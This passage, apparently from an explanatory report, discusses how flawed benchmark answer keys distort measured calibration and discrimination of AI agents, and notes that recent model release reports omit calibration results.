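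An answer key that rejects correct work makes a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence. If the key rejects correct work on a tenth of the tasks, the agent's measured success rate is 72%, and it appears overconfident by 8 percentage points. If all 24 flawed tasks in the original set rejected correct work, the measured rate would be about 42%, and the gap would be 38 points.

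An answer key that rejects correct work also lowers measured discrimination, because it counts confident, correct runs as failures. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and ranks every success above every failure, a key that rejects a tenth of its successes would make it appear to rank only 86% of the pairs correctly. The opposite error, accepting bad work, can make an overconfident agent look calibrated.

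Comparing the full and cleaned sets doesn't completely isolate this effect. The flawed tasks may also have been harder or more confusing, and hit rates rose along with calibration when the researchers removed them. A good check is to have people review a sample of the runs in which the agent was very confident but the key marked it wrong. Those runs contribute most to apparent overconfidence and are the most likely to reveal a faulty key.

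### Figures for the newest models

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The GPT-4 report had shown how post-training affected calibration, but later reports left this out. The Princeton study independently measured the calibration of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its newest models date from April and May 2026, so its findings may not hold for later ones. AA-Omniscience covers newer models, but it records whether they answer or decline, not how confident they are.

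Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already mark each answer as right or wrong, so a developer who also recorded a confidence for each answer could report calibration immediately. They want leaderboards to add a column for it. Calibration is harder to measure for long, open-ended answers, because one reply may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, and researchers haven't agreed what a single confidence for the whole reply should mean.
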